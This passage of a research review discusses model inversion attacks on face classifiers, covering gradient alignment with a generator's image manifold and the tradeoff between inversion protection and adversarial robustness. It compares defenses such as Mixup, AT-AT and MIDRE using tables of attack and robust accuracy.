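Robustness to tiny pixel changes and resistance to a search through a face generator are quite different properties, and it is not obvious why they should go together. A possible link comes from Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. A generator with k adjustable numbers can produce only a k-dimensional surface of images within the far larger space of all images with d pixel values. Let g be the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the pixels, and let J hold the derivatives of the image with respect to the code. The gradient for the code is $J^{\top}g$, so a plain gradient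 step of size η changes the image by about

$$-\eta\, J J^{\top} g$$

This change always runs along the surface. Any part of g that points away from it, toward images the generator cannot draw, has no effect. Peng, Han and colleagues measure the usable part with an *alignment score*,

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\lVert P g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where P keeps only the directions along the surface. A score of 1 means that the attack can use the whole gradient, and a random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly better than random, which helps explain why a search over raw pixels finds noise.

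They proposed that models with better-aligned gradients leak more, and tested this by fine-tuning a low-resolution face classifier to raise its alignment during training.

| Model | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Nearly doubling the score raised attack accuracy by only 3 points, although test accuracy also fell, which should have lowered attack accuracy. When the score rose further, leakage dropped below its starting level. The effect is in the expected direction for two of the three models, but it is small.

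Smith and colleagues connect this to robustness because earlier work found that the gradients of robust classifiers tend to follow visible structure, such as the outline of an eye. A face generator can draw such structure, so more of a robust classifier's gradient should survive. Their alignment scores for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub partly fit this prediction: about 0.4 for adversarially trained models, 0.14 for the undefended one and 0.02 for AT-AT. But NegLS scored 0.22, above the undefended model, even though standard PPA nearly always failed against it. Trap-MID had the lowest score, 0.01, but leaked heavily once the attack changed. Across the 48 models, alignment alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.24 on the fitted models and 0.085 on the held-out ones.

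The fit is weak partly because Smith and colleagues computed alignment along the path of standard PPA, for 15 people per model. An attack with a different loss would search through other images, where the gradients might be more useful. Robust accuracy does not depend on the inversion attack.

Peng, Han and colleagues also based an attack on their account. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over 50 altered copies of the image, so that erratic parts cancel out. Small crops, flips and rotations raised PPA's attack accuracy against an undefended FaceScrub ResNet-18 from 81.5% to 93.8%, while random noise raised it to 83.8%. Averaging over noise would be a sensible adaptive attack on AT-AT, whose planted patterns involve changes hundreds of times smaller than the noise. Neither paper from AT-AT's designers reports trying it.

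### The robustness cost of protection

If protection has to come from non-robust features, every defense should make its model easier to fool. Torp and colleagues estimated from their regression that lowering attack accuracy by 1 point reduces robust accuracy by 0.31 points at a budget of 0.0025, 5.4 points at 0.0005 and 0.91 points at the smallest budget. The 5.4-point estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.3. Each estimate also assumes that robust accuracy at the other budgets stays the same, which seldom happens.

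Zhang, Lan and colleagues use a more direct measure, the robust accuracy lost per point of protection gained:

$$\text{Cost}_{\varepsilon} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy, undefended} - \text{robust accuracy, defended}}{\text{attack accuracy, undefended} - \text{attack accuracy, defended}}$$

At a budget of 0.0005, Mixup looks like a clear exception to the tradeoff. It lost between 0.12 and 0.28 points of robust accuracy for each point of protection, while AT-AT lost between 1.30 and 1.78. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, for example, Mixup gave up 9 points of robust accuracy for 75 points of protection. The paper leaves out the budget of 0.0025 because even undefended models do badly there, but Mixup's robust accuracy at that budget was zero in all four settings, a loss of 26 points with DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub.

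The larger problem is that the ratio's denominator comes from standard PPA. Changing the attack's loss and step size removed most of the protection from the Mixup models that Smith and colleagues tested. Their data allow the same calculation with stronger attacks. Each cell below gives this ratio at a budget of 0.0005, first with standard PPA and then with whichever of the three versions of the attack worked best against that model.

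| Dataset and architecture | Mixup | AT-AT | MIDRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 0.19 → 1.02 | 1.12 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | 0.17 → 0.92 | 1.07 → 0.97 | 0.10 → 0.14 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 1.06 → 7.96 | 1.65 → 1.06 | 0.46 → 0.30 |
| CelebA, DenseNet-169 | 1.44 → no protection | 1.80 → 1.33 | 0.62 → 0.46 |

Under better attacks, models trained with Mixup leak about as much as those trained with AT-AT on FaceScrub and far more on CelebA. The Mixup models used weaker mixing than Zhang, Lan and colleagues recommend, so the low leakage reported for stronger mixing may still hold.

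MIDRE is the more serious exception. Even under the best of the three attacks, it reduces leakage with little loss of robustness in all four settings. Its test accuracy falls by 9 to 16 points on CelebA, which may account for much of its protection there, but by less than 2 on FaceScrub. Smith and colleagues close by asking whether any practical defense can reduce leakage without a matching loss of robustness. In their own FaceScrub results, MIDRE does so by roughly 30 points on both architectures. IF-GMI makes that reduction smaller with ResNet-152, and no one has yet designed an attack around both the model's false certainty and the erased training images.
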